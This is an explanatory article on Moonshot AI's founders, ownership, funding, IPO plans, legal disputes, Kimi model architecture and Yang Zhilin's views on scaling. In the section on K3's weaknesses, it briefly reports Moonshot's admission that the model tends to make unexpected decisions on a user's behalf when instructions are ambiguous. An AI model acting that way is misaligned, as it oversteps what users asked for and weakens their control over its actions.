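# Yang Zhilin and the leadership of Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi

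## Who founded Moonshot AI, who runs it and who owns it

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models. Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist, started it with several colleagues in early 2023 and runs it as chief executive. The company's Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "the dark side of the moon" and is named after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. The public knows the company mostly by the name Kimi, which refers to both its web and phone assistant and the models it runs on.

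A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and use software. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Moonshot's best-known models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the parameters for download under a licence that may set conditions.

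The company drew world attention on 17 July 2026, when it unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that K3 had topped a ranking of front-end coding ability at Arena, a platform for evaluating AI systems. Bank of America analysts put its price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though no Chinese model had cost more. The Nasdaq fell more than 1.4% in early trading that day and Nvidia's shares also dropped, according to The National. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the market's reaction excessive, much like the reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).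 Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July.

### Yang's path to Moonshot

Yang entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 to study thermodynamics, then switched to computer science. He joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), now one of Moonshot's closest rivals. These details come from a machine-made English summary of a profile in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine. Other reports confirm the profile's account of what Yang did next. He completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019, after four years. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who also directed AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, a principal scientist at Google. Yang also did research stints at Meta and Google. When K3 came out, Salakhutdinov wrote that his former student had made "truly fundamental contributions to machine learning".

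Two papers from 2019 established Yang's reputation as a researcher, and Zihang Dai was a leading co-author of both. The first, *Transformer-XL*, improved the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Transformers of the time read text in separate blocks of fixed length and carried nothing over from one block to the next. Dai, Yang and their colleagues had the model store its internal results for one block and use them while reading the next. They also described each token's position by its distance from other tokens, so that the stored results remained usable in a new block. By their measure, the model could use connections across stretches of text 450% longer than an ordinary transformer could.

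*XLNet* introduced a new way to train a language model. BERT, Google's leading model at the time, learned by filling in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. But those blanks never occur in real use, and BERT predicted each missing word independently of the others. XLNet predicted words one after another, in an order that varied at random during training, which gave it context from both sides without blanks. It beat BERT on 20 tasks.

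According to Caixin, Apple tried to recruit Yang, but he thought large companies were too slow at turning research into products. He had a start-up, Recurrent AI, with Zhang Yutao, a Tsinghua classmate, and Chen Qicong, another Carnegie Mellon graduate. Backers including GSR Ventures, Boyu Capital, ZhenFund and HSG invested almost $100 million in it. Recurrent AI also worked with Huawei Cloud on Pangu, which its developers described in 2021 as the first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Yang took part in Wu Dao, a large-model project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

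Yang already had experience of large models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He saw the release as a turning point, when good internet data, mature computing infrastructure and effective ways of training transformers had all become available. In early 2023 Yang and Zhang Yutao left Recurrent AI to create Moonshot, and Recurrent AI received a stake in the new company. Not all of Recurrent AI's investors were satisfied with the stake, and some later took the two founders to arbitration.

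### The other leaders

Zhang Yutao is Moonshot's chief technology officer. Zhou Xinyu, who played guitar in Yang's student rock band at Tsinghua, is responsible for model training. Caixin calls both co-founders. The magazine's summary leaves out Wu Yuxin, who came from Facebook's AI research group. There he and Kaiming He wrote *Group Normalization* (2018), a paper on a technique that makes image-recognition networks easier to train. Zhou and Wu had worked together before Moonshot existed, on *DoReFa-Net* (2016), which describes a method from the Chinese company Megvii for training networks with very low-precision numbers.

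The president, Zhang Yutong, is a different person from the technology chief with the similar name. She was previously a partner at GSR Ventures, one of Recurrent AI's backers. She became president in December 2025, in charge of strategy and commercial business, according to DoNews' *Kimi*, a dated archive of Chinese headlines about the company. In June 2026, DoNews carried a report that Jin Wenyi, formerly head of international business at the games company miHoYo, had joined to run the Kimi business. A month later, Moonshot registered Zhang Yutong as a director and Song Sijia as head of finance, as 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记 市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* (2026) reported.

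Accounts differ on who counts as a founder. DoNews calls Zhang Yutong a co-founder, but Caixin's summary does not. Company registration records don't settle the question because they list directors, executives and shareholders, not founders. Yang and Zhang Yutao left their previous company to start Moonshot, and Zhou and Wu appeared with Yang as its co-founders in a public question session on Reddit in November 2025. Zhang Yutong was still at GSR when Moonshot began. It seems safest to count the four engineers as the founders and to describe Zhang Yutong as president and director.

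### Who owns the company

Caixin, citing corporate filings, puts Yang's share of Moonshot's domestic entity at about 51.8%, which makes him the largest shareholder. How much control that gives him depends on the entity's role in the company. Until 2026 Moonshot used a variable interest entity, an arrangement common among Chinese internet companies because China restricts foreign investment in sectors such as the internet and telecommunications. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and that company controls the Chinese business through contracts, without owning it. According to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026), Yang held 78.968% of the domestic entity in April 2026, while outside investors had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side. The company's value therefore lay largely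 with other people, despite Yang's stake in the domestic entity.

The onshore percentages become more meaningful as investors move their holdings into the Chinese entity, and the drop from 79% to 51.8% is consistent with such a move. The 51.8% figure may already be out of date. 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026), a notice from the business news service Yicai, recorded a rise in registered capital from about 1.52 million to 2.24 million yuan in August. In September it rose again, to 11.58 million, according to 格隆汇's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), a notice from the financial news service Gelonghui. If the existing shareholders took up the September increase in proportion to their holdings, their percentages did not change. If Yang held 51.8% beforehand and others took up the whole increase, he would now have about 10%. His stake could be anywhere between these extremes, so it is unclear whether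 he still owns a majority. A prospectus would have to give the ownership split.

Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, are long-standing investors, though both also have models and assistants that compete with Kimi. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) also lists the venture-capital firms 5Y Capital, IDG, HSG (also called HongShan), Capital Today and ZhenFund. The social-media company Xiaohongshu has invested too. Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported that the delivery company Meituan led a round in spring 2026 that valued Moonshot at $20 billion. The state-owned telephone operator China Mobile and the private-equity firm CPE invested more recently, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion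 Raise* (2026).

That outlet put the total raised by September at more than $5.5 billion, which looks low. The rounds that the research firm Sacra lists in *Moonshot AI* from 2024 to July 2026 add up to $7.3 billion. That total leaves out a round of over $700 million that DoNews reported in February 2026. Nearly all of these figures come from unnamed people close to private deals, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

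| Date | Round | Reported valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million, led by IDG | $4.3 billion | Sacra |
| February 2026 | Over $700 million | $10–12 billion | DoNews |
| March 2026 | Up to $1 billion, still under way | $18 billion | DoNews |
| May 2026 | $2 billion, led by Meituan | $20 billion | Sacra, Bloomberg Law |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Sacra |
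| October 2026 | Last private round before the planned listing | About $50 billion | Sacra |

Some coverage of the July round gives a higher valuation because it uses Singapore dollars. The headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) does this, while the article gives the valuation as US$35 billion. Moonshot had set out to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion in that round.

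Revenue grew quickly over the same months, from a much smaller base. It is usually measured as annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscription and usage income over a full year. This passed $100 million by March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), then reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Sacra's figures imply about $1 billion in August, after K3, so the October investors valued the company at roughly fifty times its annual revenue. As of September, the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. Zhang Yutong said in July that recurring revenue from businesses had grown severalfold, but she gave no starting figure or period.

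Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, and after the release of K3 more than 70% of new users were outside China. Kimi had lost users in China. By Sacra's estimate, its monthly audience shrank by 55% while DeepSeek was growing, which left it with about 9 million people at the end of 2025. Moonshot now makes its money from paid subscriptions and from developers who pay by the token.

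### From "no hurry" to a stock-market filing

In an internal letter of 31 December 2025, Yang told staff that the company had raised $500 million, held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list its shares. The money would go toward buying more chips and developing K3. DoNews had reported in November and early December that Moonshot was planning an initial public offering, or IPO, for the second half of 2026. Yang played those reports down in the letter, but by late March Moonshot was weighing a Hong Kong listing and had approached the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs.

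Moonshot's circumstances had changed in three months. Two close rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January at high valuations, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were spending heavily on competing products. Demand for K3 later strained Moonshot's computing capacity, giving it another use for capital. In July the company sent shareholders a resolution to approve the listing.

The company's offshore structure was an obstacle to listing. China's securities regulator has not banned such structures, but it asks companies to show why they need one, and approvals have become rare. Caixin counted 470 filings for overseas listings in the more than three years from the start of the current system to mid-April 2026. Only 28 of them (6%) used a variable interest entity. State-linked shareholders add difficulties because they need special approval to hold investments abroad. Language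 models also fall under Chinese rules on data security and algorithm registration, which leaves the position of foreign investors unclear.

Moonshot first sought an exemption but gave up in May, when it told shareholders by email that it would dismantle the structure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Foreign funds were to keep their investments through a joint venture. On 29 July the domestic entity became a joint-stock company, the legal form that can issue shares to the public. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* interpreted the change as preparation for the capital markets, but noted that completion of the whole restructuring could not be confirmed from the registration records.

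In early September Moonshot reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which lets the exchange review the filing before the public sees any accounts. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, credits the Chinese outlet LatePost with the news. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment, having dismissed an August rumour of an imminent filing as untrue. The reported target is $3 billion. A second listing in Shanghai is also under consideration, and Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes the idea to the company's need for cash and a long queue of offerings in Hong Kong.

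The latest reported date for the listing is the first quarter of 2027. It still depends on regulators and on restructuring work that was unfinished well after the filing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 13 November, according to Sacra, that Moonshot was still deactivating its Cayman Islands company and transferring investors' stakes to the main Chinese entity. Caixin had estimated in April that a full unwinding takes six to twelve months, not counting any official review. Six to twelve months from the May email is November 2026 to May 2027, so a first-quarter listing is possible but leaves little time for delays.

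### The Recurrent AI arbitration

The planned listing also makes a dispute about Moonshot's founding more important. Five investors in Recurrent AI, the earlier company, brought a case against Yang and Zhang Yutao in Hong Kong that became public in November 2024. The investors, who include GSR Ventures, 5Y Capital and Boyu Capital, allege that the two men began raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers, or consent, from Recurrent AI's investors. TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025) describes the complaint slightly differently, as one about launching Kimi without the waivers. The difference could matter, because the investors would have a weaker complaint if they consented late than if they never consented.

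Lawyers for Yang and Zhang Yutao responded in November 2024 that the case had no legal or factual basis. Yang replied publicly the following month in a conciliatory tone, thanking all the investors who had supported him. He also offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors expected. By late February 2025, both sides had paid their fees to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre and the tribunal was in place. TechNode also reported that Zhang Yutong might face separate legal action over an alleged breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a client's or employer's interests first.

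5Y Capital is both a claimant and a Moonshot backer, so it stands to gain from a successful listing whatever the tribunal decides. Caixin reported in a profile published after the release of K3 that the two sides were still negotiating over equity and had not settled.

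## How the Kimi models were built, from long context to K3.1

Kimi launched in October 2023 as an assistant that could read unusually long texts, up to about 200,000 Chinese characters at once. In March 2024, Moonshot began testing a version that could read 2 million. Long texts require a lot of computation because of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones to weigh their relevance. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Yang had worked on a related problem in *Transformer-XL*, and long context became Moonshot's first technical focus.

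The long context window and heavy advertising made Kimi one of China's most popular assistants. Sacra's estimate of Kimi's later decline implies that it had roughly 20 million monthly users before the drop.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and its app topped the download charts with hardly any advertising. Kimi's users could switch at no cost. A better model now looked like a cheaper way to win users than advertising, so Moonshot cut its advertising and concentrated on building K2.

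### K2 and the problem of stable training

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Nearly every layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert handles every token. Only about 32 billion parameters are therefore used for any one token, so the model can be very large without a proportional increase in computation.

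The team started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, which had 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, and tested changes to it on small models. When the number of experts in use stayed fixed, every increase in the total number lowered the prediction error. A model using one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given error as a model using one in 48. A model using one in 32 needed only 1.15 times as much as the one-in-48 model, so adding experts was already helping less. A measured pattern in how error falls as a model or its training grows is called a scaling law.

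The researchers also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. Twice as many heads would have lowered the error by 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83%. The researchers wanted K2 to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents build up long histories as they work, so the trade-off seems sensible.

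Good training text was in short supply too, so the team looked for ways to make the model learn more from each token. In one method, they had a language model rewrite reference texts in varied styles and checked that the facts were unchanged. An early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewrites scored 28.9% on a test of factual questions, compared with 23.8% when trained ten times on the original.

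Another was the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few strong directions do not dominate. In earlier Moonshot experiments, it did substantially better than AdamW with the same data and computation.

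Training with Muon became unstable at larger scale. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, and the highest scores in a trial model with 53 billion parameters soon passed 1,000. Scores that high often cause sudden jumps in the error and sometimes ruin a training run.

The team's remedy was QK-Clip, a correction applied after each training step. A score comes from multiplying a "query" for one token by a "key" for another, and each head has its own weights for producing them. If a head's highest score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks those weights enough to bring it back to 100. For example, a highest score of 400 has to fall by a factor of four, so the basic version of the method halves both the query weights and the key weights. Heads below the limit are left unchanged. During K2's training, the highest scores stayed at the limit for about the first 30% of the steps and then fell without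 further adjustment. The team trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error.

K2 fixed 65.8% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 38.8% for DeepSeek-V3. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where users vote between two models' answers, and first among open models. That ranking was based on a little over 3,000 votes.

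### Kimi Linear, the agent swarm and Attention Residuals

Three months later Moonshot returned to reducing the memory and computation that long texts require. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced many of a model's attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary attention stores a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Kimi Delta Attention instead stores a summary of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, with learned settings that control how quickly each part of the old summary fades. A fixed-size summary loses detail, so the model keeps some ordinary attention layers. In a 48-billion-parameter test model, the mixture performed better than ordinary attention alone under the same training recipe. It also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens and produced text up to six times as fast at a length of one million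 tokens.

K2.5, from early 2026, could also take in images and video, but its more unusual feature was the agent swarm. An agent that researches fifty companies one after another is slow and may run out of room in its context window. K2.5 can instead act as an orchestrator, which splits the job into parts and starts sub-agents to work on them at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The team trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, because a wrong final answer does not show which sub-agent made the mistake.

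The orchestrator could fail by doing everything itself, so the team rewarded it for starting sub-agents. To discourage it from starting useless ones, they also rewarded completed subtasks. The team reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the final result. They also measured time by the slowest sub-agent in each group, so ten sub-agents taking five steps each would count as six steps, including the step that launched them. This encouraged the orchestrator to split jobs evenly rather than add idle sub-agents. On wide searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

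In March 2026 the Kimi team published *Attention Residuals*, on how a network's layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives only that total. In a deep network the early contributions become a small part of the sum, and later layers have to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence. With Attention Residuals, each layer receives its own weighted mixture of the earlier outputs, and the weights vary with the token. Keeping every output available takes substantial resources when training is spread over many chips, so the practical version groups the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and mixes the block totals. It matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation, and it slowed answers by less than 2%.

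### K3

K3 combined these techniques in July 2026. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists a context window of one million tokens. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use a form of full attention. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the model as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up for production. The main new component is LatentMoE, which compresses the data going into the experts so that they need fewer computing resources.

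K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token. With so many, some can be overloaded while others go unused. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek-V3 dealt with this by adjusting the router in fixed steps. Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the spread of the router's scores, which reacts faster when the load changes.

Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, apart from the computation needed for attention over long texts. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2,800 billion parameters per token, or 3.7%, while K2 uses about 32 billion of 1,000 billion, or 3.2%. A K3 token therefore takes about 3.25 times as much computation as a K2 token. K3 uses a smaller fraction of its experts per token than K2, 1.8% against 2.1%, but a larger share of its parameters overall because the parts that every token passes through,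 such as attention, make up more of the model.

Moonshot puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's. If that is right, the new recipe needs around 40% of the computation to reach the same quality, though the finished model is much larger and uses more computation per token. Attention Residuals could account for a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of two to explain if the gains multiply. The extra experts probably explain little of it, since K3 uses one expert in 56, compared with one in 48 for K2, and K2's tests had already shown shrinking returns. The rest would have to come from the new attention layers, the data and the training methods. Confirming the figure would require training models of several sizes with both recipes, so it can't be done from the published weights.

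After the initial training, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding work) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then combined their skills in a single model. The agents practised in isolated virtual computers, and the team created 51.2 million of these during training and evaluation. An early version of K3 also helped build the final one. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, credits the early version with most of the team's late-stage work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips.

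In the same announcement, Moonshot admits some weaknesses. K3's output can become unstable if a user switches to it in the middle of another model's session. Because it was trained on long, difficult tasks, it also tends to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Anyone may download the weights, but few individuals could run them as Moonshot recommends, because the files total 1.56 terabytes and the recommended setup is at least 64 linked accelerator chips.

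In independent tests at launch, K3 scored close to the frontier. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2026 with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51. K3 cost $0.95 per task on the index, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about a third of Fable 5's $2.75. K3 also placed first in Arena's web-development ranking, but that was based on a preliminary score.

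The results of Moonshot's own tests, listed in the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are more uneven. K3 scored 42.0 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.0 and Fable 5 at 35.0. But Fable 5 hit a fallback on 35% of those tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, behind Fable 5 at 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3.

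### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It is the same size as K3 and builds on it with much more reinforcement learning, across what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as hundreds of fields. The company also removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training. The main design change is to the 24 layers that used full attention, the most computationally demanding part of how K3 handled long texts. These layers now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method published by a rival, in which a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions to compare with each token.

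K3.1 Pro was also cheaper, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a third less than K3's launch price and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In Moonshot's tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of practical computing tasks for agents, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points in October. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported an 11-point improvement on K3, which would put the older model at 44. K3 had previously scored 57, so the index had evidently changed since July, and the 11-point gain is the meaningful comparison. China Daily ranked the new model fourth, while Willison, writing on launch day, named only Opus 5.5 above it, with 58 points. The rankings may differ because the index can list the same model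 at several settings.

Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set, according to Raschka. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. Artificial Analysis had expected K3.1 Pro to become the highest-ranked open-weight model once the weights were available. The model's October ranking among all models is out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had newer flagship models by late November.

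### The distillation dispute

Some of Moonshot's competitors attribute part of its progress to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It linked more than 3.4 million exchanges, made through hundreds of accounts, to Moonshot and said they focused on skills such as tool use, coding and computer vision. Anthropic based the attribution on request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records, so the accusation is hard for others to check. After K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used distillation for that model too.

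If the 3.4 million exchanges in the alleged copying averaged 10,000 tokens each, a generous assumption, they would contain 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text used in K2's initial training. That is far too little to account for the model's general knowledge. But the later stages of training use much less data, so a collection of this size showing a stronger agent at work could make a real difference there.

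The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3's uneven abilities as a possible sign of distillation. The model came close to the leaders on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind them in mathematics and in a British test of cyber skills. A model that learned by imitation might well be strong only where it had seen many examples. Moonshot's training choices could also produce this pattern, since the company trained specialist versions in three fields, none of which was mathematics or cybersecurity.

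K3's final training did involve distillation, since those specialists were Moonshot's own models. The dispute remains open because the specialists could have learned from Claude's answers earlier. Copying is a much weaker explanation for K3's engineering, because a developer could not learn from Claude's answers how to keep Muon stable or spread work evenly among 896 experts. Moonshot has published its methods for both. K3's first place in web development is also hard to explain by imitation alone.

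People also disagree about distillation itself. The Decoder notes that American supporters of open models increasingly see it as legitimate. Even if they are right, Anthropic's allegation of fraudulent accounts would remain a separate complaint.

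## What Yang Zhilin says about AGI, scaling and risk

Yang founded Moonshot to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since early 2024 he has explained in interviews and speeches how he expects to get there, and K2 and K3 follow those ideas fairly closely. He has changed his mind on some points, including open weights. He has said much less about the dangers of AGI than about how to build it.

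### A "pile of scaling laws"

Yang gave his fullest early account of his views in an interview published on 21 February 2024 by Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese online publication. He argued that only scaling up parameters, data and computation had really worked in seventy or eighty years of AI research. He said other techniques, such as mixture of experts, matter because they reduce errors further for the same computation.

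Yang said AI is "fundamentally a pile of scaling laws" when the interviewers asked about understanding how models work. He called this a question of trust. He said nobody would need an explanation from a model that almost never made things up, and that the right data would fix that problem. He thought alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, had its own scaling law.

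Eight days later Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News asked how likely scaling was to fail in the end. "About 0," Yang answered. He also passed on a rule from his time at Google that you shouldn't invent a new algorithm for a problem that scaling can solve. He added that the most valuable new algorithms make scaling work better. Moonshot's later work on the Muon optimizer and Kimi Linear fits that description well.

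Yang divided the technology of AGI into three layers. The bottom layer is next-token prediction combined with scaling, which is the same for every company. He said OpenAI was ahead there because it had invested in it for four or five years. The middle layer is two unsolved problems. One is how to represent everything in a common form, as a computer does with zeros and ones, so that a model can take in a 3D scene or a whole hard drive as easily as a book. The other is the shortage of training data. The top layer is the abilities that users notice, such as long context, planning and agents. Yang saw an opening for Moonshot in the top layer because the middle layer was still unsettled, so companies could build very different products.

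Yang compared today's AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord. Data is limited, he said, so the next generation must unplug the data cord and produce intelligence from electricity alone. In practice, the model would generate its own training material. He said this was already fairly easy in mathematics and programming, where the problems are well defined, but nobody had a complete solution for general problems.

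Yang expected long context to replace fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular use, which he thought would eventually disappear. A model would keep a user's whole history in its context window and work out the user's preferences from that, without changing its parameters. He pointed out that each generation of language models had lengthened the usable context, from about five words in word2vec a decade earlier to several hundred thousand tokens. At a billion tokens, he said, "today's problems will cease to be problems". But he told Tencent News that a large window means little unless the model can still reason over the text and follow instructions.

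Yang also wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial philosophy of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Part of his reason was that he expected user data to become a more important source of improvement than the base model, so a company that neglected its users might never reach AGI.

### From size to efficiency

By November 2024 many people in the industry were asking whether scaling had reached its limits. At the launch of k0-math, a Moonshot model for mathematical reasoning, Yang told reporters that initial training had room for perhaps another half or full generation of improvement. After that the gains would come from reinforcement learning, which he still called scaling. People can't write out the reasoning for every question, but they can label a hundred examples and let the model practise on the rest.

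In a long interview after K2's release in July 2025, Yang called the data wall an objective fact. He said one way around it was reinforcement learning, which does not depend on a fixed set of data. Another was the Muon optimizer, which he said made 30 trillion tokens of good text worth as much as 60 trillion. These remarks come from The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter summary with roughly translated quotations. It does not name the interviewer, but its contents match Yang's second long conversation with Zhang Xiaojun.

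In the same interview, Yang described AGI as a direction rather than a point that a company suddenly reaches. He said models already beat 99% of people in some mathematics and programming contests, but the economy would take much longer to adjust, as it did after the steam engine. This view is reasonable but harder to test than his February 2024 prediction of "some degree of AGI" within three years.

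Yang returned to the idea of turning electricity into intelligence in a speech on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) carries a rough translation of the whole speech. He described scaling as this conversion and concentrated on how to make it more efficient. He argued that because good text is finite, an optimizer that lets a model learn twice as much from each token raises the highest level the model can reach, as well as saving money.

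Yang argued for long context by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The two predict the next token equally well over the first hundred tokens, and the transformer does better only in longer texts. Agents need long context because they must keep track of many steps. Yang also described an agent's work as a search through possible actions, in which a well-trained base model rules out most of the useless ones before the search begins. He expected AGI to come first from models with extensive prior knowledge, and only later from models that start with almost none.

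Tang Jie, who once ran the laboratory where Yang studied, was less satisfied with scaling and told the same conference that it was a good but lazy method. He called for new approaches in which a machine defines its own rewards and training tasks. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a more practical reason to care about efficiency. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China and said that scarcity forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together. Yang's emphasis on efficiency follows from his theory, but a shortage of computing power might have forced Moonshot to adopt it anyway.

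Yang moved closer to Tang's position on 25 March 2026, in a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Li (2026) reported the speech for the news site Huanqiu in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*. Yang added swarms of agents to his list of efficiencies, arguing that one person might need a hundred years to build a $100 billion company but hundreds of clever people working together could do it quickly. He also predicted that AI would increasingly lead AI research. Developers had relied first on internet text and human labels, then on large-scale reinforcement learning. In the next stage, AI would write the training tasks, define the rewards and even explore new network designs, which went beyond Yang's 2024 hope that models would produce their own data.

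His view of AI as a product has shifted too. In February 2024 he thought that in fifty years AGI would be as uniform as electricity. At AGI-Next he instead contrasted intelligence with electricity, saying that a unit of power from Shenzhen is the same as one from Beijing, but a chief executive's intelligence differs from a musician's. He therefore wanted future models to have more "taste". The two remarks are compatible if the differences fade over decades, but Yang did not explain how that would happen.

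### How the forecasts have turned out

In the Overseas Unicorn interview Yang said he was quite confident of reaching models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations within a year, that is, by about February 2025. He seems to have meant Moonshot's own models. K2 came out five months after that date, and its technical report gives the figures needed for an estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. K2 has about 32 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

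6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one thirty-fourth of the forecast. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra computation for attention over long texts, but these would have had to use more than thirty times as much computation as the initial training to close the gap. Even after doubling the figure to account for Muon's efficiency, K2's training was equivalent to only 6 × 10²⁴ operations. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in its initial training, ten times as many tokens as K2 used.

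Yang was too optimistic about resources. He had also told Tencent News that chips would not be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. His error is weaker evidence against his broader theory, since K2 still ranked first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard. If anything, it supports his later view that efficiency matters as much as size.

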